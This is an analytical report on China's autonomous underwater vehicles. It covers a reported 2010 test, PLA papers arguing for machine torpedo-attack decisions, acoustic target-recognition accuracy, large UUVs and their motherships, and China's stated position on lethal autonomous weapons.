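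Tracking and recognition were still active research problems at Harbin in 2026. In *Forward-looking-sonar-based recognition and tracking method for small targets in UUV formation operations*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve vehicles' weak ability to keep recognising and tracking a small object as they approach it. One of the researchers also works for an institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, so the university still has links with the defence industry. The work is weak evidence about whether the 2010 vehicle could recognise a decoy, because small objects are harder to recognise than a submarine and the method uses sonar images instead of passive listening. It does suggest that a vehicle able to recognise whatever it meets was still some way off.

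### One decoy on a planned route

If the test happened as Chen reported, the vehicle carried out a complete attack, from detection to a hit, in the open sea. That would be a real achievement for 2010, because the software would have had to handle much more noise from waves, echoes and passing ships than in a tank.

The encounter was heavily scripted. People chose the area and the route, decided what the vehicle should hunt, and placed something that sounded like the target within range. Before the vehicle entered the water, they had settled most of the questions a captain would ask, so the decision to fire was one they had delegated to it. The depth also suggests a controlled setting. A large loaded cargo ship can extend more than 10 metres below the surface, so a sensible team would have kept the vehicle away from the main shipping lanes.

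A single hit is weak evidence of reliability. A vehicle that hit only once in twenty attempts on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of hitting on its first try, and the report does not give the number of attempts. If the torpedo had its own homing sonar, as most do, it could also have found the decoy after a fairly inaccurate shot.

The test shows even less about telling friend from foe. According to the article's summary, the vehicle used artificial intelligence to identify the decoy's "origin", and DroneDJ writes that the vehicle determined the decoy to be an enemy. Neither account mentions a friendly submarine, merchant ship or fishing boat that the vehicle had to recognise and leave alone. If the only submarine noise in the area came from the target, a program that attacked anything resembling a submarine would have passed.

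Such a program would raise many false alarms in busy waters. Suppose a vehicle recognises 99 per cent of enemy submarines and mistakes 1 per cent of other vessels for one. If it meets 200 other vessels and one enemy submarine on a patrol, it will on average raise about two false alarms for each correct one. It would be more likely to misidentify a friendly submarine than a cargo ship, because the submarine sounds more like the target.

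Researchers could estimate how often the vehicle would attack the wrong vessel by sending it past many vessels that it should not attack. If it passed about 300 without attacking any, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent. The reports of the 2010 test do not mention such a trial.

The vehicle fired at a machine that imitated a submarine, the only safe way to run such a test. But navies also use noise-making decoys to draw torpedoes away from real submarines, and an opponent could place a few in the vehicle's path and let it use up its weapons on them.

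Synergia Foundation's *Submarines weaponized with AI* quotes a researcher named Luo, who expected uncrewed submarines to be limited to "specific, relatively simple tasks" because underwater conditions can become too complicated for a robot to understand. Attacking one decoy on a planned route is that kind of task, unlike hunting submarines in the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese, Taiwanese and other vessels share the water.

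## A PLA Navy academy's case for machine decisions on torpedo attack

The Harbin researchers behind the reported 2010 test argued that a vehicle must decide for itself because it has no crew. In April 2023, Ma and colleagues at the Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao added poor communication as a second reason in the *Journal of Unmanned Undersea Systems*. Their paper is the clearest openly published Chinese argument that weak communication means an armed vehicle must make its own attack decisions.

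The lead author, Ma Liang, is a professor who studies underwater weapon launch, and a defence innovation programme funded the work. That shows official interest, but Ma and colleagues offer their ideas as a reference for future research, not as doctrine telling the navy's forces how to fight. They report no experiment, and their examples of large military vehicles, such as the Orca, are American. The navy may have rejected these ideas or secretly gone well beyond them.

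### What the vehicle has to decide

Ma and colleagues start from the claim that an armed vehicle has to complete its "torpedo attack decision" by itself. This decision covers the kind of attack, the choice of torpedo, the firing position and the route to it. It does not include choosing whom to attack. Identifying the target and working out its movement are preconditions for the decision, so the paper is mostly about how to attack and much less about whether to.

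On a crewed submarine, the commander adjusts the route as the situation changes, with a computer's help. Ma and colleagues write that an uncrewed vehicle's planning software has to make these adjustments itself, because underwater communication links have long delays, low bandwidth and weak connectivity. For the same reason, software has to combine information from different sources, which varies in format, scale and noise, into one picture without a person's help. They consider this the main difficulty.

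This reasoning is sound for the route. Suppose the approach takes 20 minutes and the commander is 50 km away. A short report and a reply take about 68 seconds, so the commander and the vehicle could complete at most 17 exchanges, and each correction would arrive more than a minute after the observation it was based on. But approving the attack would take only one exchange.

Ma and colleagues also cite speed as a reason for machine decisions. They write that acting first is the key to autonomy, and that the methods crewed submarines use tend to involve a trade-off between speed and trustworthiness. But they also expect that a vehicle will seldom face an urgent threat, because it is cheap and losing it matters little, and that it can usually prepare its attack properly. If so, it could often wait a minute for an answer, unless asking would expose it.

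### Orders and control modes

People have a larger role in the paper's mission descriptions than in its argument for autonomy. In one mission, a group of vehicles watches a foreign port and attacks on instructions sent by sound, or by satellite when the vehicles surface. In another, vehicles wait near a shipping route and surface at intervals to fix their position, report and receive orders. A vehicle that finds a target can attack on command or pass the information to the submarine that launched it. For patrols near China's own ports, the paper mentions no order to attack.

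The phrase for attacking on command means roughly "attack autonomously on order". This approach suits a poor communication link because a person only has to send permission, which takes a few bits, and the vehicle works out how to carry out the attack.

But off a foreign port, the order may come from either a shore command centre or an uncrewed "command vehicle". In the second case, one machine would be ordering others to attack, unless someone ashore had approved its decision.

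The timing of the order also matters, because it largely determines how much the commander knows when giving it. If a vehicle receives permission at the surface, before it has found anything, that permission can only cover a certain kind of target in a certain area. For a person to approve an attack on one particular vessel, the order has to come after the vehicle has reported that vessel. Ma and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

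The paper describes two ways of controlling a vehicle's weapons. In semi-autonomous mode, the commander can intervene in the launch if the situation calls for it. In autonomous mode, the equipment launches the weapon by itself and the commander only monitors the launch. The paper uses the familiar labels for these roles but gives them weaker meanings.

| Label | Usual meaning | Meaning in the 2023 paper |
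|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | a person must approve the attack | semi-autonomous mode: the commander can intervene |
| Human on the loop | a person watches and can stop the attack | autonomous mode: the commander monitors |
| Human out of the loop | nobody can approve or stop it in time | no such mode |

The weaker meanings matter most when the link drops, because a launch that needs no approval can still go ahead. Either mode could therefore leave people out of the loop for much of a mission.

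Human control would also end earlier than on a submarine, whose crew can guide some torpedoes by wire after firing them. Ma and colleagues write that uncrewed vehicles cannot yet do this as crewed submarines can. The torpedo would have to find the target with its own sonar, and nobody could correct a mistake after launch.

Ma and colleagues consider human control over the launch very limited in both modes compared with a submarine, where the commander is present. They call handing authority to an autonomous weapon "a very serious matter" and insist that its decisions must be accurate and trustworthy. As a safeguard, they propose making the machine more reliable, but they do not propose requiring a person to approve each attack.

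### From rules to learning

According to Ma and colleagues, most existing attack software combines simulations with if-then rules. They consider such rules too rigid for unfamiliar waters and an opponent who reacts. The number of situations also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million.

They propose machine learning instead. Deep learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data with layered neural networks, would combine information from different sensors. The software would learn from simulated encounters and a small number of real trials before the mission, then keep learning in use. They also propose reinforcement learning and point to Chinese studies that used it for air combat.

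A commander can read a rule before launch and know what the vehicle will do when it applies, an advantage that the paper does not take into account. Nobody can read a trained network this way, and if it keeps learning at sea, the software that makes the attack may differ from the software that passed its tests. Training in simulation is also risky because the software learns the simulator's mistakes. Some of the speeds and distances printed for the simulated chases by groups of vehicles were physically impossible.

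The methods in the paper address uncertain data, slow decisions and software that responds poorly to its surroundings. None directly addresses trust, though Ma and colleagues hope that better decisions will earn it. Their conclusion, more cautious than their proposal, is that machine learning is fairly mature at recognising patterns but not yet ready for engineering use in reasoning, so simulation and older methods would still be needed. AI reasoning has improved greatly since they submitted the paper in January 2022. That helps with planning an approach, but much less with interpreting a faint or misleading sound.

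### Better links instead

Ma and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese paper in which people make the decision to attack. *Underwater Attack–Defense Confrontation System and Its Future Development* (Xie, Yang and Gong, 2019) describes a group of vehicles that searches an area and sends what it finds to a crewed platform. The people there decide whether to attack, send the order, and then judge from the result whether to attack again. In another scenario, weapons wait under water until a distant command vessel activates them and sends an order.

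This arrangement needs much better communication, so Xie and colleagues call for networked vehicles, seabed fibre, buoys and moorings to carry messages over long distances. Ma and colleagues instead respond to the weak communication link by making the vehicle more capable. Both approaches are technically reasonable, so how much a navy delegates to machines depends partly on what it decides to build.

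An opponent can also attack the network. A vehicle that needs an order to fire has to hold fire if the nearest buoy is gone, and a navy that expects to lose its network early in a war may not accept that. Xie and colleagues leave some room for firing without an order, since their general description of an attack allows the attacker to follow either orders from above or a strategy set in advance.

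### Decoy vehicles with minutes to respond

Zhang and Dong (2023), of the Institute of War at the PLA Academy of Military Science in Beijing, reach a similar conclusion about autonomy without relying on the weak communication link. In *Study on Key Performance and Operational Applications of Underwater Acoustic Countermeasure UUV*, they propose vehicles to protect ships from torpedoes that home in on sound.

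Existing decoys offer limited protection. In an earlier simulation that Zhang and Dong cite, the torpedo still attacked the ship about 60 per cent of the time even when the decoy was loud. The vehicles they propose would wait quietly or cruise slowly until they detected a torpedo. They would then choose for themselves whether to lure it away, drown out its sonar or set it off, and change their approach if that failed.

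The case for autonomy here is based on how little time there is to respond. Zhang and Dong write that ships usually detect such a torpedo only a few kilometres away, which leaves a few minutes. At 20 metres per second, a torpedo covers 5 km in a little over four minutes. One exchange of messages with a commander 50 km away would take more than a quarter of that. Even with an instant link, a person would struggle to direct several vehicles in the time available.

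Autonomy is also easier to accept when the target is a torpedo, because it has nobody aboard. A decoy that reacts to a whale by mistake will often waste only energy, although one that explodes could do harm. But the same paper gives these vehicles an offensive role, escorting a group of torpedoes towards enemy uncrewed vessels. Zhang and Dong do not discuss who would approve such an attack, or human approval in general.

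They say the greatest difficulty in underwater defence is recognising an incoming torpedo accurately and in real time. A torpedo is much smaller than a submarine, and the vehicle has only moments to tell it from everything else in the water.

### Can the vehicle tell what it has heard?

In 2021, CSET judged that the recognition systems in modern autonomous vehicles were "not robust enough to reliably detect undersea targets, let alone engage them in combat". Some later test scores look much better. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) reports about 96 per cent accuracy for a standard neural network on DeepShip, a public collection of recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. However, the network was trained and tested on recordings from the same distribution.

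Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniqueShip* that a network can score well by memorizing a ship if recordings of that ship appear in both the training and the test data. They compared tests of this kind with stricter ones in which every test ship was new to the network. The team works for the American company Kitware, and the US military research agency DARPA funded the study. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an used a similar separation between training and test ships.

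| Study and collection | Choices for the network | Accuracy, ships may overlap | Accuracy, new ships only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues, VTUAD | four ship types or no ship | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, DeepShip | four ship types | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, UniqueShip | four ship types or no ship | 82.6% | 66.5% |
| Cao and colleagues, DeepShip | four ship types | – | 69.4% |

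Random guessing among four types would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the networks have learned something general about ships. Even at best, they still misjudge about three in ten new ships. The Xi'an team had 4,521 hours of recordings, but adding its own labelled recordings to the DeepShip training data raised the best score by only about one percentage point.

A survey from Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Review of Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition Technology* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), concludes that results depend heavily on how researchers split their data.

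An attack decision also needs more than a ship's type. The closest test to telling a friendly submarine from an enemy one may be the Xi'an team's attempt to identify individual ships. The network had to match ten-second clips to one of 50 known ships, with about two hours of recordings for each. It chose correctly 53 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for random guessing, and the right ship was among its top five choices about 70 per cent of the time. That accuracy is impressive but far too low for choosing a target. The network also could not reject a ship from outside the 50, so it would have identified any other ship as one of them.

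These tests may be easier or harder than the real task. They used recordings of mostly civilian ships within 2 km, or 4 km in the VTUAD test. The labels came from radio signals that ships broadcast, which a submerged submarine cannot send. Only about one labelled clip in 290 in the Xi'an collection came from a military vessel. But a submarine may differ more from a cargo ship than a tanker does, and a vehicle could listen for minutes instead of ten seconds. Longer listening would probably help, but how much is uncertain because clips from the same encounter share background noise and echoes. Hashemi and colleagues also describe their networks as lightweight, so larger ones might do better.

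The PLA Navy may have better recordings than the public has. CSET saw signs in the navy's research that it was building libraries of acoustic signatures, and the Navy Submarine Academy has its own recognition specialists. *An Overview on Underwater Acoustic Passive Target Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2023) surveys how neural networks can classify sounds and clean up and enlarge a small set of recordings.

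Even a secret library of recordings would have too few different submarines, because a navy can record its own for as long as it likes but will encounter only a few foreign ones. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of different ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio raised it by about one. If that trend continued, raising accuracy from 66.5 to 90 per cent would take more than 500 times as many ships.

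Chinese vehicles have done better with imaging sonar, which sends out sound and builds a picture from the echoes. In reservoir tests, the vehicles that Xu and colleagues developed at Harbin recognised simulated divers, simulated mines and other vehicles more than 90 per cent of the time. But imaging sonar has a short range and makes noise, and reservoirs are much calmer than the sea.

On the public evidence, CSET's judgement now seems too harsh about detecting nearby ships, which newer networks do fairly well. It still holds for identifying them. Ma and colleagues would give the vehicle authority only if its decisions were accurate and trustworthy, and published recognition systems do not yet meet that condition for choosing a target at sea.

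### Chinese writing in 2026

More recent Chinese work still points towards greater autonomy. Yan and Zhang (2026), in a study of the design of large vehicles, describe a profound shift from pre-programmed control to a high degree of autonomy. *Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies*, a survey of crewed and uncrewed craft working together, identifies a conflict between making such a system autonomous and keeping it controllable.

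In *The implications of military unmanned maritime vehicles* (2026), Chen Xidi of the China Institute for Marine Affairs and Li Lun of the PLA National Defense University, who give their own views, worry more about mistakes. They write that AI's picture of events at sea cannot be completely predictable or accurate, and that errors could lead to mistaken attacks and collisions. They want international law to restrict where uncrewed craft may go, what they carry and how they fight, and they want tighter controls on the spread of highly autonomous and lethal designs. These limits would not require a person to approve each attack.

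Chen and Li also see military benefits in removing the crew. They write that with no sailors at risk, leaders face less political pressure and may feel able to authorise more dangerous operations. That makes it more important who gives the order, since the prospect of losing a crew would no longer restrain the decision. Chen and Li do not draw that conclusion, and the government's position on autonomous weapons comes from its diplomats, not from academics.

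## The large vehicles shown in 2025 and the ship being built to carry them

China's navy has paraded large underwater vehicles twice, but has published almost nothing about what they can do. The HSU001 appeared in Beijing on 1 October 2019. The HSU100 and the AJX002, each roughly four times as long, followed on 3 September 2025. Most other information comes from analysts, who study satellite images and use the trucks in parade photographs to judge scale.

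### What China has said

China Daily's *March-past of China's V-Day parade begins with flag-guarding echelon* (2025), an official Xinhua report, lists a new underwater vehicle, a boat and a mine-laying system but gives no size, range or weapon for any of them. CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025) says the maritime formation is capable of hidden deployment, blockade, "independent target identification" and group attacks. Two weeks earlier, Major General Wu Zeke had told reporters that everything on display was Chinese-made and in active service, according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

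CGTN's sentence covers the whole formation, so it is unclear which vehicle can identify a target or whether a person would have to approve an attack. The claim about group attacks goes well beyond the published research, in which groups of vehicles have hunted a moving target only in simulation. CGTN also wrote that the parade's land robots "can be operated remotely", but did not write this about the maritime formation. The difference fits the fact that seawater absorbs most radio signals, though one sentence of parade commentary is weak evidence of how the navy would use its vehicles.

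### Reading the masts

The HSU001 is about 5 metres long and 1 metre wide. In *Chinese HSU-001 LDUUV*, the independent naval analyst H. I. Sutton (2019) judged that it was mainly for reconnaissance. Its twin propellers suggested slow cruising fairly near the surface, and it seemed to have mounting points for equipment on both sides. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) considers it too small for underwater combat, though it might lay a few mines.

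The HSU100 has a wider body than the AJX002 and two retractable masts, which handlers raised for the parade. The *Sullivan White Paper* (2026) lists cameras and electromagnetic sensors on the masts and a sonar array along the hull, and describes the vehicle as unarmed. With its masts raised, it could look around and pick up radio signals from just below the surface. The masts might also carry a satellite antenna, which would let it report without fully surfacing.

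The AJX002 is 18 to 20 metres long but only 1.1 to 1.2 metres across. Sutton, in *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme*, thought it was almost certainly armed, because such a large vehicle without substantial masts would be a poor scout. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* identifies it as a minelayer. Apart from a small sonar for avoiding obstacles, it has no visible sensor that could find a ship. The small dome on its back is probably an antenna that works only at the surface.

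If that reading is right, the AJX002 needs little autonomy. It has to follow a route, avoid obstacles and release its mines in the right place, all of which people can plan before launch. The mine then has to make the harder judgement about what to attack. Official coverage of the parade described a new mine, shown in a separate formation, as able to identify and attack targets by itself.

### The craft off Hainan

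The largest vehicles were not in the parade. Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* reported in September 2025 that China was testing two craft 40 to 42 metres long off Hainan. Sutton later estimated their lengths at about 35 and 45 metres. China has not announced either vehicle. The vehicles in the parade were only about half as long, so Horowitz is probably mistaken in writing that at least one of the two took part.

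| Vehicle | Estimated length | Visible masts or antennas | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSU001 | 5 m | unclear | reconnaissance |
| HSU100 | about 18–20 m | two retractable masts | reconnaissance |
| AJX002 | 18–20 m | one small dome | laying mines |
| Two craft off Hainan | about 35 m and 45 m | no traditional submarine sail | long missions, probably with torpedoes |

The roles in the table are analysts' estimates. Even the lack of a crew on the two largest craft is an inference, which Naval News drew from how China houses and launches them. TWZ's *Giant Uncrewed Submarine Put Forward By Chinese Shipbuilder* supports that inference. It describes a model of a large uncrewed diesel-electric submarine that the state shipbuilder CSSC exhibited in 2024. The submarine's advertised missions included attacking ships, laying mines and launching smaller vehicles.

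Naval News points out that a crewed submarine of this size typically carries eight heavyweight torpedoes. The new craft also have room for larger sonars, and with no operators aboard, they would need artificial intelligence to interpret their data.

China keeps the two craft in floating docks, which carry them out to sea before releasing them. One reason is secrecy. Another is that steering an uncrewed vessel through a port is difficult and usually against the port's rules, according to *Second Chinese Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (Sutton, 2026). A vehicle on the surface in port has a good radio link, so poor communication cannot explain the use of docks. Either the navy does not trust the vehicles' software or remote pilots near other ships, or it has decided that a dock is easier.

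### Weeks without contact

In *China's Innovative new Uncrewed Submarine Mothership*, Sutton (2026) estimates the range of the largest craft at 10,000 nautical miles, or about 18,500 km. Covering that distance at 4 knots, a plausible cruising speed, would take about 104 days. Horowitz infers from the AJX002's size that it has a range of at least 1,000 nautical miles, which would take about ten days at the same speed.

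Going faster shortens the voyage but wastes range. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, and so does the energy needed for each mile. If R₄ is the range in nautical miles at 4 knots, the longest possible voyage at v knots, in hours, is about

$$T(v) = \frac{R_4}{4}\left(\frac{4}{v}\right)^3$$

A craft with a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 4 knots could travel only 2,500 nautical miles at 8 knots, a trip of 13 days. At 20 knots, the claimed top speed that Horowitz lists, it would run out of energy after about 400 nautical miles. The formula leaves out the power that the electronics use, but it shows why a vehicle built for distance would travel slowly and be away for a long time.

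At 4 knots, the craft could travel about 9,300 km from home and still return. The giant low-frequency transmitter in central China has a design range of 3,000 km, which the craft would pass after about 17 days if it sailed straight away from the station. For about 70 days of the 104-day trip, it could not count on receiving even a short coded order without coming up. By the time it reached its farthest point, its launch orders might be almost two months old, and the political situation could have changed.

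The vehicle may have to come up anyway to run its engine. Diesel fuel stores far more energy per kilogram than batteries, so a range of 10,000 nautical miles probably requires a diesel generator, which needs air. The vehicle would have to surface or raise a snorkel to recharge, and a mast above the water can also carry an antenna. If a charge lasted three days, a 104-day voyage would give the vehicle more than 30 chances to report, correct its position and receive new orders, but an opponent could spot the mast each time.

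### The ship in Shanghai

In September 2026, *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) reported that a ship about 205 metres long was under construction at the Hudong-Zhonghua yard in Shanghai. The stern has an opening with no floor, through which 12 vertical arms can lower a cradle into the sea. A dry hangar of about 95 by 17 metres lies further forward. Sutton's figure of up to four craft is reasonable, because two 45-metre craft would fit end to end with 5 metres to spare and the hangar is wide enough for two rows. The cradle can handle one craft at a time.

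The main alternative explanation is that the new ship is a research vessel. A Chinese plan published in 2025 included a similar lifting system for a deep-sea research vessel, but that design was smaller and kept its submersible on an open deck. Sutton thinks the new ship's size and enclosed hangar make a civilian role unconvincing. ChinaTechNews' *China's potential mothership for underwater drones sparks speculation* (2026) reports that an imagery analyst working separately for the *South China Morning Post* also saw a frame in the dry dock that seemed to fit the stern opening.

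The military has not commented on the ship, and Honrada (2026) writes in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision* that a civilian use remains possible. Sutton does not know whether the navy or the shipbuilder will operate it. Carrying large undersea vehicles still looks by far the most likely purpose, because the ship's opening is about 55 metres long and the largest known vehicles are 45 metres.

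A second, smaller ship of the same general type appeared in Guangzhou in October. *Second Possible Chinese UUV Mothership Appears in Guangzhou* (Luck, 2026) estimated its length at about 150 metres from short social media videos whose authenticity was still unconfirmed. A week later, Sutton put it at about 180 metres. The 30-metre difference, for a ship in plain view, suggests that estimates for the submerged craft may also be rough.

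### What a carrier would change

A carrier could release a vehicle much closer to its patrol area. At 4 knots, the vehicle would need less than two days to travel 300 km, compared with 17 days for 3,000 km. Being carried across the ocean would also save the vehicle's own energy, as Honrada (2026) points out in *China's new drone mothership targets US undersea edge*. Staff aboard could load the latest orders, charts and intelligence by cable shortly before launch, whereas a vehicle sailing from China might arrive with information that was weeks old.

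The ship would also improve recovery. It could call the vehicle in by sound, guide it through the last metres with light or magnetic coils, and connect a cable once it was in the hangar. Engineers could then listen to all its recordings, check what its software had classified, ignored or misidentified, and correct the software before the next trip. No acoustic link can provide this form of human control, but the engineers would find mistakes only after the vehicle had acted on them.

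Between launch and recovery, the carrier would make less difference. Even if it stayed in the area and could exchange messages with vehicles up to 100 km away, it would cover only about 31,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the South China Sea. At 100 km, a question and its answer would still take more than two minutes to travel, and the data rate would be about 1 kbit/s at best.

Honrada also warns that opponents could track the ship by radar or by eye and use it to narrow down where the vehicles are. In a war, the carrier would therefore have good reason to leave after releasing them, and contact would again depend on the vehicles coming up. A shorter transit would not necessarily mean less time out of contact, since the navy might use the saved energy for a longer patrol.

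### A missile vessel that has to surface

Another Chinese design avoids much of the communication problem by operating near the surface. *China's New Trimaran Submarine* (Sutton, 2026) describes a three-hulled submersible on trial in the Bohai Sea, probably with 16 or more missile tubes. The ship designer Rachel Pawling estimated its displacement at about 900 tonnes and concluded that the missile hangars leave too little room for a crew. It has a small open bridge, but Sutton thinks this is for a pilot entering and leaving port.

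The vessel has a snorkel, runs its diesels while submerged and probably has to surface to fire. Its missiles could have a range of around 1,500 km, far beyond the reach of its own sensors, so another platform would have to send it the target's position by radio. The same message could include a person's approval to launch, adding almost no data. If the navy let software make that decision, the limits of underwater communication would not be the reason. The vessel might have to launch without the latest update if an opponent jammed its radio, but aerial drones have the same problem.

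### "Weak observation and communication"

The fullest recent Chinese discussion of autonomy on large vehicles comes from Harbin Engineering University, which was behind the reported 2010 test. *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* (Yan, Zhang and Xu, 2026) mostly covers design trade-offs, such as range against weight and speed against noise. But it also describes the sea as an environment of "weak observation and communication" and explains how this disrupts the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making.

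The vehicle observes mostly by sonar, which is not very precise or quick, and it has to map the seabed and locate itself on the map as it moves. It has trouble orienting because its estimated position drifts, and correcting the drift may make noise. The acoustic link is too poor for people elsewhere to help much.

The vehicle therefore has to make its own decisions. According to Yan and colleagues, it has to analyse what it finds, notice changes around it and reorder its tasks. They see a conflict between reliable algorithms, adaptability and limited onboard computing power. With a perfect link, people ashore could supply position fixes, computing power and judgement, which would ease most of these problems but would not make the sonar picture clearer.

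Acting is the step they discuss least. Their list of difficulties covers sensing, communication, navigation and decisions, but not the use of weapons. They bring up automatic attack when they describe Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon, and call for better technical control and clear responsibility, but they do not extend that call to Chinese vehicles.

They rate path planning, obstacle avoidance and sailing in formation at technology readiness level 5 to 6, on a nine-level scale that ends with systems proven in use. Those middle levels roughly mean that a component or prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Modular payload sections and fuel cells are at level 7 to 8, so the hulls and power systems are more mature than the software. Most intelligent functions are still laboratory demonstrations or prototypes. Decisions learned by trial and error can also be hard to explain.

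羅 and 陳 (2026) are more alarmed in *Assessing the Progress of China's Underwater Warfare*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal. They write that China is moving from testing uncrewed underwater craft to deploying them in combat roles, with AI decision-making on board. Both accounts could be right, because a navy can deploy a vehicle with modest software if its task is simple enough, as the AJX002's may be.

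Yan and colleagues also compare national approaches, describing American work as aiming for a high level of general autonomy, including cooperation between many platforms, and Russian work as aiming for complete long-range missions. Chinese work concentrates on specific tasks such as avoiding obstacles, reconnaissance and group cooperation, with an emphasis on defending and watching nearby waters. They link the difference to strategy and industry as well as to the sea, since the US Navy wants vehicles that can operate alone for months.

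This is hard to reconcile with the craft off Hainan. A range of 10,000 nautical miles is far more than coastal defence requires, so either Sutton's estimate is too high or China's aims are wider than the academics describe. If the estimate is right and the software handles only specific tasks, the most sensible missions would be simple, such as sailing to a place, waiting there and following a stored plan. Yan and colleagues similarly write that the American Orca's low speed, poor manoeuvrability and weak underwater communication suit it to hidden deployment in advance. In their example, weak communication limits the choice of missions instead of increasing the demand for autonomy.

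Long voyages also require autonomy unrelated to targets, because one leaking valve or software fault can end a mission and no engineer is aboard to fix it. Yan and colleagues want vehicles to average tens of thousands of hours, perhaps 100,000, between failures. If failures are random, a vehicle that averages 10,000 hours has a 22 per cent chance of at least one failure during a 2,500-hour voyage, compared with about 2.5 per cent for one that averages 100,000. Testing vehicles for that long would take too much time and money, so Yan and colleagues recommend designing them to detect faults and reconfigure themselves. Vehicles would need these abilities even with a good communication link.

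They expect AI to take over whole missions, but they also expect mixed groups in which crewed craft keep command and uncrewed ones do the dangerous work. They sum this up as uncrewed equipment within a system that includes people.

### Other reasons to remove the crew

Horowitz lists several advantages of uncrewed vehicles, none of which depends on communication. The vehicles cost less than submarines, take less time to build and put no sailors at risk. A navy can also deploy them in large numbers and deny owning them. He adds that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. He does not mention a shortage of trained submariners, which could be another motive, since even a small crewed submarine needs a few dozen.

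The cost argument weakens as vehicles grow. Yan and colleagues estimate that the reliability needed for months at sea raises the price of one vehicle to between ten million and a hundred million, presumably in yuan. That is up to about 14 million dollars, far less than a modern crewed submarine costs but too much to treat the vehicle as disposable.

These advantages explain why the vehicles have no crew, but whether software or a distant operator replaces the crew depends much more on the poor communication link. Even with better links, China would probably want some autonomy under water, because it evidently values autonomy where communication is fairly easy. CGTN described the parade's land robots as able to move independently and work in groups, although their operators could control them by radio. A navy that wants deniability may even have a reason to avoid contact, because a vehicle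 that regularly communicates with its base is easier to trace to its owner.

Imitation of the United States probably played a part, especially early on. Asia Times' *China embraces UUVs in undersea warfare* (2020) describes a Chinese magazine article about the HSU001 that opened with a long discussion of American systems. *Study on the development and application of foreign extra-large unmanned underwater vehicles* (Zhang and Hua, 2024), a paper from the PLA Academy of Military Science, classifies foreign designs, most of them American. But studying a rival's equipment is normal and does not prove copying.

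Communication limits explain the newest craft less well. In 2025, Sutton wrote in *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* that no other country was developing anything comparable to the 45-metre type. Better energy storage may account for some of the growth in size, since CSET attributed the dominance of small vehicles in China's earlier fleet partly to battery limits. Strategy may account for more. According to CSIS's *Building Undersea Power*, the 2020 edition of the Chinese military text *Science of Military Strategy* treats the deep sea as a new arena of conflict.

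## China's stated position on lethal autonomous weapons

The Chinese government explains its position on autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This UN treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. A Group of Governmental Experts does most of the detailed work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States disagree about the exact definition, and China has proposed its own.

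### Five characteristics

In December 2016, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers, according to Kania (2018), *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. China's next paper, in April 2018, dropped that support and only asked states to consider fully how general legal norms apply. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

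Campaigners at the meeting noted that the delegation limited the ban to use. Countries could therefore still develop, build and store such weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones.

The April 2018 paper gave LAWS five characteristics:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
2. Autonomy: nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon during the entire process of carrying out a task.
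3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, there is no way to stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The Chinese military's own definition was much broader. Kania quotes a 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. An armed version of the vehicle in the reported 2010 test would fit that definition, but it would not fit the diplomats' because the vehicle attacked only what sounded like a submarine.

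### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military uses of AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. China Daily, a state newspaper, summarised it as a call for weapon systems to remain under human control, and for international rules to prevent AI from becoming the decision-maker on the use of weapons. The second demand is strict if read literally. The following month, the Navy Submarine Academy researchers who wanted vehicles to make their own torpedo attack decisions submitted their paper to a journal. Their proposal is in tension with China's stated position but does not flatly contradict it, because the paper did not address the choice of target.

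The position paper also urged countries never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, which Asia Times compared to a promise of no first use. Such a promise limits a country's reasons for using a weapon but still allows it to build one. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) made that objection and called the position paper "gibberish".

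China made its fullest statement in the summer of 2022, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The paper proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons are those with "all of the five characteristics" from 2018, which the paper repeats in nearly the same words. The ban would be a legal one, again modeled on the ban on blinding lasers.

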